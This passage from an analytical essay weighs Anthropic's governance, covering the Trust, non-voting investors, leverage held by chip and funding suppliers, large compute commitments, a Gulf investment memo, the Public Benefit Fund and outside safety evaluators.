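The best defence of the Trust is that it only needs to be a backstop for the rare occasion when the founders do something any sensible outsider would recognize as wrong. For that purpose, a former Fed chairman may be as good as a machine learning researcher. On this view, the Trust's quietness so far is evidence neither for nor against it, because an untested backstop looks the same from outside as a powerless one.

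### Money that comes without votes

Investors have less formal power over Anthropic than over almost any company of its size. According to the prospectus, holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Taking money from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX, an early backer that later collapsed in a fraud, may reflect badly on the founders' judgement, but it never gave him a vote. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold a stake of about 8% in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a page on the share-trading site Augment.

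The final prospectus put Amazon's holding at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, before a small dilution. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, so the cap must measure something different or have changed. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of stock, all non-voting, in a private sale alongside the public one. A defender can reasonably say that Anthropic has raised more than $100 billion at once without giving any of these companies the power to outvote the founders or the Trust.

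Critics answer that a supplier does not need a vote to influence Anthropic if it can cut off its funding or chips. Five of the seven private buyers already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Broadcom offers $42 billion in notes, at 9% compounding interest, to help Anthropic pay the rent on its chips. A revenue target gives a company a reason to release its next model on time, whoever elects the board. Zinner rightly cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

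Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in cash before the sale, which brought in about $117 billion more. Anthropic can therefore easily afford a delay of six weeks, and probably one of several months. A halt of several years would leave it owing hundreds of billions of dollars for computers it had little use for, and its founders say they would accept such a halt if safe AI proved impossible.

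Amodei has acknowledged this kind of pressure. In July 2025 *Wired* obtained a memo in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but argued that a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should benefit from its success. He wanted the money without strings and still opposed building the most important data centres there. But he recognized that the hope of further investment could give such backers a soft influence that would be harder to resist later. Seeking this money is hard to reconcile with his "entente" of democracies, and he makes the critics' argument about money without votes about as well as they do. He was candid in a message he expected only colleagues to read, which counts somewhat in his favour.

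Public shareholders bring a milder form of the same pressure. They cannot dismiss anyone, but they set the price of the stock that employees own. By Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan Anthropic gave them in its prospectus is recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A month later, Amodei asked Congress for speed limits on recursive self-improvement. The two positions are consistent if the limits bind everyone. If Congress does nothing, shareholders will have invested in the plan without the limits.

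The Public Benefit Fund, which Amodei cites among his costly choices, does not change who can overrule the founders. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into it for donations to charities or other support for its mission. That is about 5% of the company, worth some $70 billion at the offer price of $83. The shares carry no vote, so the founders gave up no control, and all the shareholders bear the cost in proportion to what they own.

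### What outsiders have measured

Neither the Trust nor the shareholders can easily judge how dangerous a model is, so outside evaluators have to do some of that work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies on their safety practices. Its panel of experts assesses areas such as risk assessment, governance, published safety policies and plans for controlling much more capable systems. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its preparations against existential risk. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later signed the statement against Anthropic. That is consistent with the grades, which can show that Anthropic does more than its rivals and also that every company does too little.

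METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, has done something closer to an audit by reviewing Anthropic's report on the risks from its own models. According to Mowshowitz, METR doubted the report's methods but agreed that the risk is low. This is the most favourable outside finding, because it concerns the level of danger rather than Anthropic's ranking. However, it applies to the models under review and is weak evidence about a successor that can do its own research.

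Embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a company, could in principle close that gap, since they can examine a model while its developer is still building it and using it internally. Anthropic has agreed to host them. What they measure will depend on the access they get, and their value will depend on whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. Until Congress passes the kind of law Amodei wants, Anthropic will still decide how to respond to an evaluator's unfavorable findings.
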